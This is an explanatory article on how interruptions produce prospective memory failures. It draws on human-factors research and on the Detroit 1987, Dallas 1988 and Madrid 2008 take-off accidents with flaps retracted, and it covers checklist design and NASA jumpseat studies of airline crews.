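# Interruptions, task resumption and prospective memory failures in operational work

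## What an interruption leaves to be remembered

In research on work, an interruption is an event that takes a person away from an unfinished task they intend to resume. Psychologists, ergonomists and specialists in human-computer interaction study interruptions because the person then has to remember both to return to the task and where to start again. *Classifying computer-mediated communication (CMC) interruptions at work using control as a key* (Russell, Jackson and Banks, 2021) traces the subject to the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik, who concluded in 1927 that interrupted tasks are more likely to stay in memory.

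Being able to recall an unfinished task is of little use to someone who does not think of it at the right moment. Prospective memory is the ability to remember to carry out an intended action later. In *Remembrance of Things Future*, a review written at NASA's Ames Research Center, Dismukes (2010) found only a few papers on prospective memory from before 1990 and more than 434 by 2009.

### The timeline

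The usual vocabulary comes from *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, by Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003). Suppose a man is baking bread from a recipe. The baking is the primary task. He has just added the yeast when the phone rings. The ring is the alert, and the few seconds between it and the first words of the call are the interruption lag. In that time he might lay a spoon across the recipe to mark his line or tell himself "salt next". The phone call is the interrupting task. (Trafton and colleagues say "secondary task", and add that neither task's name implies anything about its importance.) The resumption lag is the time from when he hangs up to his first action on the bread. When he reaches for the salt, he has resumed the primary task.

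People at work often like to reach a natural stopping point before they attend to an interruption, which lengthens the interruption lag. If someone walks in and starts talking, there may be no interruption lag at all. The resumption lag also varies, but it never reaches zero, because switching takes time even between very simple tasks. The interruption lag matters because people can use it to prepare. Trafton and colleagues expect preparation to raise the suspended goal's activation, which in memory models determines which memory comes to mind. In their experiment, people who had a warning did resume faster at first.

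A resumption lag is easy to measure when both tasks run on a computer. It is the time from the primary task's reappearance to the first click or key press. Some of that time is the ordinary thinking that comes before any action, so Trafton and colleagues subtracted each participant's average interval between actions and called the remainder the disruption score. The lag doesn't measure whether the first action is correct, so a baker who adds the yeast a second time without hesitating would have a short one.

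### A memory task nobody chose

A baker at work doesn't need to remember to keep baking, but if he stops to answer the phone, he has to remember to resume afterward, with nobody to remind him. Dodhia and Dismukes (2009) argue in *Interruptions Create Prospective Memory Tasks* that interruptions in general create this kind of memory task, and that it is a hard one.

Someone who decides in the morning to buy milk on the way home has time to form the intention and connect it with a place. An interruption, however, often takes attention away so abruptly that the person forms no explicit intention to return to the task. According to Dodhia and Dismukes, the intention is then only implicit in the original goal, which for the baker is having bread, and the person depends on coming across something that brings that goal back to mind. The right moment to resume is also hard to recognise. The person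 has to judge when the interruption is over, because no single sight or sound marks it, and something else often begins just as it ends, as when the baker puts down the phone and a child asks where her shoes are.

To see how often people fail under such conditions, Dodhia and Dismukes had students answer exam-style questions on a computer, in 20 blocks of 11. Five of the blocks broke off two seconds into a question, and a block of another type replaced them. The students were told to finish the interrupting block and then press a key to go back. If they did not press it, the computer continued to the next block. In the basic version, 22 students went back only 48% of the time after interruptions of less than two minutes. Participants said afterwards that they had understood the rule but had not thought of the interrupted block when they could have returned to it.

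That figure was measured under rather unfavourable conditions. The interrupted block had vanished from the screen, a new one followed within seconds, and pressing the key at the wrong time sent the student back through questions already answered, which discouraged pressing it just in case. The figure therefore can't be taken as the rate at which people forget interrupted work in general. It does show that students could fail to go back even when the instruction was simple and they had understood and practised it before the experiment began.

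Not everyone would call these failures of prospective memory. Dismukes reports that Kvavilashvili and Ellis (1996) reserved the term for cases in which a person has formed an explicit intention for a particular occasion, which would apparently exclude interrupted tasks that nobody resumes. Dismukes prefers the broad use because people in all these situations regard themselves as having forgotten, and because the situations have enough in common to study together. The broad use is more convenient for anyone trying to prevent the omission. The narrow use is still helpful because if a person never formed the intention, the error occurred when they left the task, and a better memory afterwards would not have corrected it.

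The baker needs to remember both the intention to go back to the bread and the fact that step four was finished. Memory for facts and past events is called retrospective memory. Every deferred intention (an action a person still means to do but has put off or been drawn away from) has a retrospective component, which is what the person meant to do. Dismukes observes that this component is usually simple, as with the milk, and that people more often fail to think of the intention at all than forget its content. It is less simple for an interrupted procedure, because the person must also remember where they stopped.

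The two memories can fail separately. Participants in prospective memory experiments who fail to do a task on some or many trials have little difficulty saying afterwards what they were supposed to do and when. A person who walks into a room on purpose and cannot think what the purpose was has the opposite problem. Trafton and colleagues imagine a returning worker asking two questions that are separate in a similar way, "what was I doing?" and "what was I about to do?" Answering the first helps with the second only if the worker knows the procedure well enough to work out the next step.

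The state of the work is also often visible. *Task Interruptions*, a review chapter by Trafton and Monk, describes observations of office workers who, on returning from an interruption, could tell roughly what they had been working on by looking at the screen. But the screen helped only once they had turned back to it, just as a half-filled bowl shows a baker where the work stopped only if the baker is in the kitchen.

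### Slow, wrong or not at all

If someone returns to an interrupted task, the simplest outcome is that they are slow to resume it. The baker comes back, stands over the bowl for ten seconds, works out that the salt comes next and adds it, so he loses time but the bread is fine.

He may instead resume at the wrong place, by skipping a step or repeating one. Trafton and Monk mention that a person who has only thought about a step may believe he has done it and go on to the next. Dismukes describes a technician who was preparing an intravenous bag and was about to reach for the last ingredient, sodium chloride, when a colleague called him away. He came back a few minutes later and left the ingredient out. The patient who received the bag developed a dangerously low sodium level and had to stay longer in hospital. Dismukes treats the case as a failure of prospective memory, which is true of the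 sodium chloride but not of the task as a whole, since the technician did return to it. If the only measure were whether he resumed, the case would count as a success.

In the remaining outcome, the person does not resume the task, as when the baker finds the bowl in the evening. Pilots have left checklists unfinished after an interruption and taken off, with fatal results. Such cases are hard to count because a person may come back late or may have decided that the task was no longer worth doing. Trafton and Monk cite an office study in which people resumed an interrupted task on the same day about 77% of the time, but the other 23% or so cannot all be counted as forgetting. An experiment can settle how to count these cases by setting a deadline. Dodhia and Dismukes counted a return if it came before the end of the next block.

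Much of the evidence on interruptions bears on only one or two of these outcomes. Dodhia and Dismukes point out that the primary task stays visible on the screen in the usual computer experiments, so participants do not fail to resume it. Such experiments can show that people become slower, make more errors or feel more anxious, but not how often they would have forgotten to return. Remedies are also specific to particular outcomes. A bookmark helps a reader find his place once he opens the book, but he may need an alarm to remind him to open it.

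### Events that resemble an interruption

Authors use the word "interruption" for a wide range of things. In *Failures Due to Interruptions or Distractions*, Couffe and Michael (2017) define it by four conditions. A person temporarily suspends a primary task, intends to return to it and complete it, takes up a new task, and does so because of an event. The event may be expected or unexpected, and may arise inside or outside the person.

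A distraction also pulls attention away, but the person does not take up another task. If the baker looks up at a passing lorry, he may lose count of the spoonfuls and make an error, but he has no suspended task to remember. Couffe and Michael concede that the border is unclear, because a person has to process a distraction to some extent before deciding whether to respond. For Russell and colleagues, the difference is that only an interruption requires the person to do something. Jett and George (2003), in *Work Interrupted*, instead count distractions as one of four kinds of interruption, alongside intrusions, breaks and discrepancies. Figures for the frequency of interruptions are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the observers used.

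In planned task switching, a person knows beforehand that they will alternate between tasks. A cook who alternates between stirring a sauce and chopping onions has not been interrupted. *Daily synchronous work interruptions*, a study of employees, excludes such switching by adopting Puranik and colleagues' (2020) definition of an interruption as an unexpected suspension of progress. Dismukes gives another reason why laboratory studies of switching are a poor guide to forgetting: the experimenter usually signals each switch, and the switches are so frequent that participants are unlikely to forget one.

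A person who deliberately postpones a task also has a deferred intention, even though nothing interrupted them. In principle, they have time to decide when to do the task and to arrange a reminder. An interruption can turn into a postponement if the interruption lag is long enough. In an example from Trafton and colleagues, a phone rings during a conversation, and the person who wants to take the call first asks the colleague, "Can I find you in your office in 20 min?" He has now made an explicit promise for a specific time, though he may still forget it.

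Lapses of monitoring are the least like interruptions, although they can end just as badly. Dismukes gives the example of pilots who find more fuel in one tank than the other. They run both engines from the fuller tank for some minutes while doing other work, and must keep checking the gauges to switch back in time. Pilots report becoming absorbed in the other work and forgetting to check often enough. They meant to keep shifting their attention between the two tasks, but it stayed on one, even though nobody had called them away and they had suspended nothing. Dismukes counts this as prospective memory too, because no one tells the pilots when to look.

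### The person who interrupts himself

Some interruptions are self-initiated, as when a writer stops in the middle of a paragraph to look up train times. In these cases, the timeline has no alert. Russell and colleagues exclude them because their definition covers only electronic messages from outside. Couffe and Michael include them and cite workplace observations in which about 40% of interruptions were self-initiated. Katidioti, Borst and Taatgen (2014), in *What Happens When We Switch Tasks*, describe them as at least as common as external interruptions in real work.

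Self-interruption may have less of an advantage over external interruption than it seems to, even though the writer can choose the moment and finish the sentence first. Katidioti and colleagues found that people's pupils widened several seconds before a self-interruption, which they attribute to the decision to switch. The writer therefore spends at least some of the time before leaving the task deciding whether to go. *Interrupting yourself can be more disruptive than being interrupted by someone else* (Jarrett, 2016) reports an experiment in which self-interruption did more harm than external interruption in certain contexts, and it also connects the harm with the effort of deciding.

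The writer is therefore not a useful case for a study of alerts, but he belongs with the baker in a study of memory, because he too has left a task half done and has to remember to return to it and find his place.

### The person who waits for a machine

Russell and colleagues conclude that a person who stops work to await an important email has not been interrupted, because waiting has become the current activity. That seems right for someone who only waits, but few people only wait. An analyst who starts a calculation that will run for about twenty minutes, for example, may open her mail. Waiting means delaying an action until some time or event, as *Fragmented Moments, Balanced Choices* (2024) puts it, and it typically leaves people fairly free to choose what to do in the meantime.

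If the machine alerts the analyst when it finishes, the calculation that was her primary task now interrupts her mail. If it finishes silently, she has deliberately postponed a task and must also monitor the machine, much like the pilots with their fuel gauges, who also know only roughly how long the process will take. She has to check more than once. Dismukes notes that participants in experiments sometimes miss the moment to act even though they checked the clock only seconds earlier.

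The analyst can remember exactly where she left off and still have to find out where the work now stands, because the calculation went on without her and may have stopped with an error after two minutes. The baker's bowl is much as he left it, so if he remembers step four he can go on to step five. Trafton and Monk remark that when circumstances change during an interruption, a person may have to plan again before resuming.

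## Airline accidents after forgotten checklist items

Airline accidents are among the best-documented cases of skilled people leaving out a step they knew well. Onboard recorders capture the airplane's movements and cockpit conversation, so investigators can often determine to the second what the pilots did, though they can determine much less about what the pilots remembered.

In three of these accidents, the immediate cause was that the pilots took off with the wing's slats and flaps retracted, and an alarm that should have warned them did not sound. Slats and flaps are movable panels along the front and back edges of the wing, respectively. Pilots extend them for take-off because they give the wing more lift at low speed.

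### Detroit, 1987

Northwest Airlines flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, crashed on 16 August 1987, seconds after taking off from Detroit. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) reconstructs the taxi to the runway.

At Northwest, the first officer normally extended the flaps and slats with one lever soon after the airplane left the parking area, and he did not have to tell the captain. Both pilots then confirmed the setting as the first item on the taxi checklist, which crews usually finished within a minute or two of starting to taxi. That evening, around the time he could have moved the lever, the first officer had to listen to a new recording of airport information. The controller had also assigned a different runway, the shortest of the three available, so the first officer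 looked up whether the airplane was light enough to use it. The captain then missed a turn, and another controller gave them a new route.

By the time the first officer had finished, the airplane was well past the place where he normally set the flaps. The NTSB thought the pilots might then have overlooked the omission out of habit, because the flaps had always been out by that part of the taxi and both pilots could assume they were out now. They mentioned two items from the taxi checklist, the take-off speeds and the trim, but the captain never called for the list and the first officer never asked him about it.

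The pilots had one more clue at the start of the take-off run, when an automatic throttle system would not engage because they had skipped another setting on the same checklist. They corrected that setting before the airplane reached 100 knots and continued the take-off. The flap and slat indicators were outside or at the edge of the area pilots normally watch during take-off. The NTSB calculated that with the slats out, the airplane would have passed at least 400 feet above the first light pole it struck.

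The take-off warning should have sounded when the pilots advanced the throttles, but it did not. Investigators attributed the failure to a loss of electrical power in part of the warning unit, most probably at a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. They could not determine whether someone had opened the breaker, whether it had tripped unnoticed, or whether it looked closed but passed no current. The last explanation was plausible because three of 19 such breakers from Northwest's other airplanes of the type conducted no current after several cycles on the bench, even when closed.

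### Dallas-Fort Worth, 1988

On 31 August 1988, Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed on take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth, and 14 people died. The crew had shut down one of the three engines to save fuel in a long queue. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1989), the airplane was fourth in line when the captain ordered the engine restarted. About a minute and a half later, the controller told the crew to pass the airplanes ahead and line up on the runway. He cleared them for take-off 39 seconds after that.

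In *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings*, Dismukes describes a crew rushing to complete its preparations. When the flight engineer read the flap item aloud, the first officer quickly answered, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light," meaning that both sets of flaps were at 15 degrees and the slats were out. The crew had set neither. Unlike at Detroit, where nobody had asked the question, the first officer was asked and probably gave the usual answer without reading the instruments.

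The missing cue is harder to identify in this case. Until March 1988, Delta crews extended the flaps only after starting all the engines. A new rule then allowed them to do so at any time after leaving the parking area, though another page of the manual still advised that they normally wait until all the engines had been started. A crew that shut down an engine in the queue and restarted it near the runway may therefore not have associated extending the flaps with any one moment. The NTSB also found from interviews that Delta's crews and managers were unsure which crew member was responsible for verifying the flap position.

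A mechanical failure kept the take-off warning from sounding. After the Detroit accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had prepared a bulletin telling its inspectors to review take-off warnings at every airline, to prevent such failures. Headquarters approved it in June 1988. It reached the office responsible for Delta on 30 August, the day before the crash, and the inspector mailed it to Delta two weeks after the crash. The FAA then examined 1,190 Boeing 727s and found 35 anomalies in their take-off warnings.

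### Madrid, 2008

A similar accident happened two decades after the Detroit crash, involving the same type of airplane. Spanair flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, published its final report in 2011.

The crew had taxied out and come back because the heater of an outside temperature probe was running on the ground, where it should have been off. A technician disconnected the heater, and the pilots restarted their preparations. The first officer was about to reach the last item of the after-start checklist, the flaps and slats, when the captain told him to request permission to taxi. They did not go back to the item. On a later checklist, the first officer recited the expected flap setting, much as the first officer at Dallas had done. The captain's instruction is the clearest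 interruption in the three accidents.

The commission could not establish with certainty why the warning was silent. One relay tells both the warning system and the probe heater whether the airplane is on the ground. A fault in that relay could have caused both the overheating that sent the crew back and the silence of the warning. (NTSB investigators had tested the equivalent relay from the Detroit airplane and found it working.)

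### Five accidents in 27

Dismukes puts the two American crashes in a larger group. Between 1987 and 2001, investigators found crew error to be a causal factor in 27 major US airline accidents. Dismukes, in *Concurrent Task Management and Prospective Memory*, counts five in which the accidental omission of a normal step was pivotal. Besides Detroit and Dallas, they are:

- LaGuardia, 1994: the crew did not switch on the heating of the probes that measure airspeed. The airspeed readings were wrong, the crew abandoned the take-off at high speed, and the airplane ran off the runway.
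- Houston, 1996: the crew did not set the hydraulic pumps to high pressure before landing. The landing gear did not extend, and the airplane landed without it.
- Little Rock, 1999: the crew did not arm the spoilers, panels that reduce the wing's lift after touchdown. With other errors and a wet runway, this left the airplane unable to stop in time.

Five of the 27 accidents is about 19%, but this is not a measure of how often crews forget steps, because neither number includes crews who left out a step and either noticed it or had no accident. With only five cases, judging one or two of them differently would change the share considerably. Dismukes, not the NTSB, classified these accidents as memory failures, based on the NTSB's reports.

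### Could it happen to any expert?

Dismukes argues that these were failures of prospective memory, to which skilled people in general are vulnerable. He reasons that each forgotten step was simple and that the pilots had performed it on thousands of earlier flights, so lack of knowledge or skill cannot explain why they omitted it. The NTSB agreed, at least about the Detroit crew, whom it described as competent, highly experienced and well regarded by their peers. It considered none of the distractions they met to be extraordinary.

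One claim is that experts carry out routine steps as part of a learned sequence, without deciding on each one beforehand. The end of the previous step or the sight of the parking area reminds a pilot to set the flaps. If that cue is missing, or appears while the pilot is busy with something else, nothing may prompt the action. The Detroit accident fits this description closely, since the first officer was listening to the recording and consulting a manual when the aircraft passed the usual place for setting the flaps.

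For a forgotten step to lead to an airline accident, the second pilot and the checklist must also fail to catch it. In *Prospective Memory, Concurrent Task Management, and Pilot Error*, Dismukes and Nowinski explain that a crew can forget to use a safeguard just as it can forget the step the safeguard protects. They conclude that expertise greatly reduces the risk of forgetting how to do something, but protects less against forgetting to do it and may sometimes make forgetting to do it more likely.

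The argument is plausible, but Dismukes overstates it by writing that in each of the five accidents the crew ran the associated checklist without discovering the lapse. The NTSB found that the Detroit crew never performed the taxi checklist. This matters because a crew that answers a checklist item wrongly needs a different remedy from a crew that never starts the list.

The investigators also put much of the blame on poor discipline. At Detroit the captain left it to the first officer to begin the checklists, and he started three conversations unrelated to the flight. The crew had also taxied past their gate on arrival, and on the way out the first officer did not change radio frequency when told to. The NTSB judged that they performed below the standard of an airline crew. At Dallas it included the captain and first officer's "inadequate cockpit discipline" in the probable cause. It also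 found that no unusual airplane movements, changes of ground frequency or weather could have distracted them. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the pilots had broken federal rules by chatting with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before take-off.

These findings are compatible with a memory failure. Northwest's procedure required the captain to call for each checklist and the first officer to ask for it if he did not. Once the captain stopped calling, starting a checklist depended on the first officer remembering it while busy. The NTSB likewise wrote that the crew's habits made them more susceptible to distractions and memory lapses. The findings therefore count against the idea that all experts are equally exposed to such lapses. A NASA psychologist told the Detroit hearing that in simulator studies, crews who read their checklists as prescribed tended to perform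 better, though his group had not finished the research or published any conclusions.

Boeing figures that the NTSB quoted in both reports also suggest, but only weakly, that careful airlines had removed the risk of crew-caused accidents. Over ten years, 16% of the airlines flying Boeing airplanes had above-average rates of crew-caused accidents, and these airlines accounted for more than 80% of all accidents. Another 80% of airlines had no crew-caused accidents, but such accidents are so rare that many airlines, especially small ones, would have none in ten years by luck alone.

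A crew's loose habits are weak evidence that those particular pilots were careless if such habits were normal at their airline. The NTSB noticed that neither pilot at Detroit seemed uncomfortable with how they were working. It took this as a sign that other Northwest crews worked the same way, but could not establish how many did. The evidence was better at Delta, where an FAA team had reported lapses of cockpit discipline in 1987 and associated them with a policy of giving crews as much discretion as possible. Inspectors who returned after the crash still saw lapses in "a small but significant percentage of cockpits", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Post-Crash Survey Faults Delta for Continued Cockpit ‘Lapses’*.

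Hindsight is a problem for both explanations. Once investigators know that an airplane crashed, a missed turn or a radio on the wrong frequency looks like a warning sign, though crews presumably often make such slips and land safely. Dismukes has the same problem because he starts with an omission and then looks for the missing cue. An equally thorough search would probably find some departure from the usual pattern on most flights. To show that missing cues cause omissions, he would need to compare these flights with others on which the cue was also missing but the pilots remembered the item.

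There is little direct evidence of what the pilots were thinking. Both pilots at Detroit died, and the NTSB could not determine conclusively why the first officer had not lowered the flaps. It considered that he might have postponed the step on purpose because he expected the new runway to require a different setting. In that case, he intended to lower them later and forgot. He might instead have come to believe that he had already lowered them, which would have left him nothing to remember. A reminder to return to the postponed task could have helped with the first error, but only checking the flap indicator would have revealed the second.

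The Dallas pilots survived and testified. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that all three were sure the flaps and slats had been out, although none specifically remembered anyone extending them. Investigators found the flaps and their lever in the retracted position. The pilots' testimony is the closest thing to direct evidence in any of these cases, and it fits the idea that they inferred the step from what usually happened. But they were speaking to an official inquiry into their own conduct, and had an interest in being sure. Disinterested witnesses made the same mistake at Detroit, where two Northwest first officers in other airplanes recalled seeing flight 255 with its flaps extended. They had been watching at dusk, and recalled the flaps as they look on every normal take-off.

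Dismukes calls his account of the mental processes "quite speculative". The accidents establish only that experienced crews left out steps they knew, and that in at least two of the three take-off accidents other work had displaced the step from its usual place.

### Why a checklist can fail in the same way

A checklist spares pilots from remembering each item, but they still have to remember to start it. The NTSB noted that this was harder for Northwest's taxi checklist than for its others. Closing the cabin door prompted the crew to begin the before-start list, starting the last engine prompted the after-start list, and reaching the runway's holding line prompted the before-takeoff list. The crew could do the taxi list at any point between the parking area and the runway, so no event reminded them of it. They also had to do it when they were busiest with radio calls and directions.

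The checklists were printed on a folded card, several to a section, and a completed list looked the same as one that nobody had begun. The taxi and before-take-off lists were on the same section, so the pilots could go from one to the other without turning the card over. The NTSB described alternatives already in use. One airline had a mechanical panel on which the pilot slid a cover over each finished item, and some newer airplanes had a lighted list on which the pilot switched off the lamp beside it. Both recorded the crew's progress so that the pilots did not have to remember it.

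An earlier change had also removed a later check of the flaps. Until 1985 crews set the flaps to 15 degrees for taxiing and adjusted them before take-off, so the before-take-off checklist included them. The airline then had crews set the final position at the start of the taxi and added the item to the taxi checklist. It kept the later item only temporarily, deleting it in December 1986, eight months before the accident. The Detroit crew did go through the before-take-off items, though not in the prescribed manner. A flap item on that checklist might have prevented the accident if the pilots had looked before answering.

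A professor of management sciences from the University of Miami told the Detroit hearing that he knew of no research on checklist design and had found little advice in handbooks beyond legible type and easy handling. The NTSB called for such research, and in 1990 Asaf Degani and Earl Wiener published a study for NASA, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*. They pointed out that a paper list has no marker for the current item, so a pilot who breaks off has to remember where he stopped and may resume at the wrong line, a sequence error. They advised designers to put the most critical items near the top, where crews are likely to reach them before an interruption, and to repeat items such as the flaps on a later list. They also wanted a final line for the crew to announce that the list is complete.

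Their advice applies differently to the three accidents. At Madrid the flaps were the last item on the after-start checklist, and the crew might have reached them before the captain spoke if they had been listed earlier. At Detroit the flaps were already the first item on a checklist that nobody started, so repeating the item would have been more useful. Repetition did not save the crews at Dallas or Madrid, who reached a flap item and gave the expected answer without adequately checking the instruments.

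### Warnings and the checks on them

The take-off warning is a backup for crews who have missed every other safeguard. The Miami professor worried that pilots come to rely on such devices. He described crews who should announce that they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude but wait for an alert at 700 feet before saying "a thousand to go", which makes the backup their first defence. Nobody showed that the crews at Detroit or Dallas relied on the take-off warning in this way, and a crew that believes the flaps are out has no reason to think about the warning.

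The warning could also fail without the crew knowing. The Detroit airplane had a light for failures inside the warning unit, but it did not respond to a loss of power from outside. The NTSB wanted that changed. After Dallas, the FAA ordered airlines to test the take-off warning on their Boeing 727s every 200 flight hours and to repair any faulty part before the next flight.

After the Detroit accident, the manufacturer recommended testing the takeoff warning before every flight, and some operators of that airplane type began to do so. The test detects a system that has already failed, but the NTSB noted that it cannot detect a failure that occurs later, during the taxi. In 2008, Spanair's procedures required the test only before the first flight of the day, and flight 5022 was not the airplane's first flight that day.

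## Interruptions and deferred tasks on ordinary airline flights

Accident reports cannot show how often an interruption in the cockpit does no harm, because investigators study only the flights that went wrong. In 2000, Loukia Loukopoulos, Key Dismukes and Immanuel Barshi of NASA's Ames Research Center began studying routine airline flights, with funding from NASA and the FAA. They chose the Boeing 737 because many airlines fly it. Their book *The Multitasking Myth* (2009) describes the study.

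According to Dismukes, one of the three researchers watched 60 scheduled flights by 36 crews at two major airlines from the jumpseat, a spare seat between and behind the two pilots. The other two went through one airline's simulator training for first officers. The team also sat in on classroom training and studied the flight operations manuals, which prescribe almost everything a crew does from before engine start to shutdown. They could then compare the procedures in the manuals with what instructors teach and what crews actually do.

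### Preparing a Boeing 737 for departure

The differences began before the airplane left the gate. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi, 2001) examines this preflight phase using the first 20 flights, all at one airline.

According to the manual, each pilot prepares the cockpit by completing a "flow", a fixed sequence of checks and settings performed silently and from memory, panel by panel. The preflight flow has more than 50 items, some with several actions. Setting up the autopilot control panel, for example, takes ten actions. The crew then reads a 13-item checklist that repeats the most critical parts of the flow. The procedure assumes that each pilot can find a quiet time to complete the flow alone.

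Crews changed the sequence even when nobody interrupted them. The units that track the airplane's position and movement take between 5 and 17 minutes to align, and the crew cannot enter data into the flight management system, the computer that holds the route, until the units have finished. Most pilots therefore switched the units on as soon as they boarded. They did the other items on the same panel at the same time, which moved part of the flow earlier. Whichever pilot arrived first might also do some of the other's items, and Loukopoulos and colleagues were not sure how the two kept track of who had done what.

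The pilots had to defer other items. They needed paperwork to program the flight management system, but critical documents often arrived only when the airplane was ready to leave, so the crew had to finish programming it while taxiing. Almost every item in the flow depended on something the pilots did not control, such as the weather or whether fueling was complete.

Loukopoulos and colleagues give an example, assembled from several observations, of how people coming to the cockpit interrupt a captain's work. She has just started her flow when a gate agent reports a problem with a passenger. She listens, decides that it can wait, does the next couple of items, and stops again to discuss the passenger with the first officer. When she returns to the flow, a flight attendant hands her the final passenger count. Later she learns of a faulty seat in the cabin and has to notify maintenance, make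 sure someone enters the fault in the logbook, and see that something is done about it before departure. She has left the flow four times, once by her own choice. Each time she had to remember to go back and find her place among more than 50 items, in a cockpit that often gives no obvious sign of which ones she has finished.

Some omissions at this stage cause no delay. If a pilot forgets to set the markers on the airspeed indicator, the crew should notice during the taxi checklist, and setting them takes a moment. Forgetting the window heat may delay the take-off, because it needs ten minutes to warm up.

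### Putting off a step during the taxi

Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi (2009), in *The Perils of Multitasking*, similarly compared the manual's description of the taxi to the runway with what an observer saw from the jumpseat. In the manual, the crew obtains permission to taxi, completes two checklists and lines up for take-off, with each task at a predictable point. The observer saw the first officer wait for a gap on a busy radio frequency before speaking. When the runway changed, the crew had to go back to the charts and the performance figures. When there was slush on the taxiway, the captain delayed extending the flaps so that the wheels would not throw slush onto them, and then had to remember to extend them just before take-off.

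The researchers' diagram of these disruptions combines many flights, so it shows what can happen during a taxi but not how many disruptions a crew should expect on one flight. Crews handled most of them, apparently with little effort and few errors. The researchers still became uneasy because the situations closely resembled those in incident and accident reports.

As with the accidents, that resemblance is weak evidence, because the article does not compare how often crews forget postponed steps with how often they forget the same steps in their usual place. The article does report that one participating airline revised its procedures to reduce overlapping tasks and that error rates then fell substantially, but it gives no figures.

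Remembering a postponed step can also make pilots forget another one. In February 2009 a crew at Birmingham, in England, abandoned a take-off at 155 knots because the nose would not lift. The pilots had delayed extending the flaps because of slush. They remembered to extend them later but forgot to set the stabilizer trim, which adjusts the tail for take-off. Loukopoulos and colleagues mention that the crew had been concentrating on remembering the flaps, but was also worried about the weather and trying to meet a take-off time.

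### Five situations that depend on prospective memory

Dismukes's group combined the jumpseat observations with accident and incident reports, and concluded that cockpit work relies on prospective memory in five kinds of situation. Dismukes and Nowinski call the first an episodic task, one the pilot does not usually perform at that point in the flight. A controller might ask a crew descending through 15,000 feet to report when they pass 10,000. The crew has to remember this for perhaps five minutes and keep checking the altimeter while doing other work.

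Habitual tasks are the routine steps of a procedure, such as setting the flaps. Dismukes describes an experienced airline captain who landed his private airplane with the wheels up. The captain said he usually lowered the landing gear when he saw the runway pass under the wing as he circled to land. That day he flew straight in, so that cue was missing. This is only the captain's own explanation of his mistake, but it fits Dismukes's account of missing cues.

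Sometimes a pilot has to replace a habitual action with an unusual one. Suppose crews leaving a certain runway almost always turn left to a heading of 300 degrees, and a controller tells one crew to turn to 330 instead. The pilots understand the instruction, but they are busy after take-off and may set 300 out of habit. Kvavilashvili and Ellis's narrower definition also excludes this error, because the pilots did think of an intention, though the wrong one.

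The captain with the faulty seat is an example of someone interrupted during a task. The common error after an interruption is to go on to the next task and leave the interrupted one unfinished. Dismukes suggests that a pilot may remember starting the task and mistake this for a memory of completing it. This mistake would be easier to make for someone who has done the same preparations thousands of times, perhaps once already that day.

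The last situation is interleaving, or alternating between tasks that all need attention, as the pilots with the uneven fuel tanks had to do. A first officer who reprograms the flight management system during the taxi must also follow the captain's route and answer the radio. If the computer rejects an entry, the first officer may forget to look up from it.

A habitual task can become an episodic one. A captain who puts off setting the flaps because of slush, for example, may not realise that this step is now easier to forget. The difference also matters for research because most laboratory experiments on prospective memory use episodic tasks, while all five of the accidents that Dismukes attributes to forgotten steps involved habitual ones.

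### What pilots report about forgetting

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme that NASA runs. In *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read a random fifth of the 2001 reports on airline operations, 1,299 in all, and found 105 that described memory errors. Pilots had made 75 of these errors, about 6% of the sample, and controllers or maintenance workers had made the other 30. All but one of the pilots' errors were failures of prospective memory. In the exception, a crew recalled another crew's clearance instead of their own.

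The researchers then assigned each of the 74 reports to the factor that seemed to matter most. They attributed 27 to missing cues, 19 to a failure to keep monitoring something, 14 to habit and 14 to an intention that the pilot had not formed clearly enough. These numbers depend heavily on judgement. Two of the researchers agreed on the categories by discussing each report, and many reports fitted more than one. Nobody can observe how clearly a pilot formed an intention, so the researchers had to infer it from the pilot's account of forgetting.

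In 13 of the reports, a crew had landed without clearance, 12 of them because the crew forgot to change from the approach controller's radio frequency to the tower's. Approach controllers usually tell crews to change frequency immediately, but in reports that Nowinski and colleagues quote, the controller had told the crew to do it later, on reaching a particular point. By the time the pilots could act on the instruction, they were busy with the landing. Most of these crews noticed the mistake soon after touchdown, when they went to change to the ground controller's frequency and found the radio still set to approach.

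In another report, a pilot switched on two fuel pumps to use up about 800 pounds of fuel from the center tank, and started a clock with no alarm to help judge when to switch them off. The pilot became occupied with whether the airplane could safely climb, then looked up and saw that the tank had just reached zero.

None of this shows how often pilots forget things, because the 6% is a share of reports and nobody knows how many similar errors went unreported. A pilot who never notices an omission cannot report it, and few would file a report about a missed item that a colleague pointed out a second later. Pilots also gain some immunity from prosecution by reporting, which gives them a reason to report the errors most likely to get them into trouble, such as landing without clearance. Many of the reports had too little detail for the researchers to tell whether memory was involved, so they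 think their count is probably much too low.

The same problems affect the ratio of 74 to 1. Dismukes and Nowinski conclude only that prospective failures are more frequent, more consequential or more memorable than retrospective ones, or some combination. Retrospective failures may also be rare because pilots have long practice and can look up much of what they might forget, such as a radio frequency.

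Voluntary reports can still show that other crews make the same type of error as the crews who crashed. In 2009, Loukopoulos and colleagues searched the same database for the previous decade and found more than 50 reports of crews trying to take off without flaps. The warning horn stopped many of them.

### How often crews catch a deviation

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, wanted a count of departures from written procedure that did not depend on what pilots chose to report. Berman, an airline pilot, observed another 60 flights from the jumpseat at three airlines, one of which accounted for only two of the flights. He noted every departure he could see, however small, and recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight.

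| Where the deviation occurred | Deviations | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the airplane and the other pilot | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| Primary procedures, such as flying, navigating and setting systems | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

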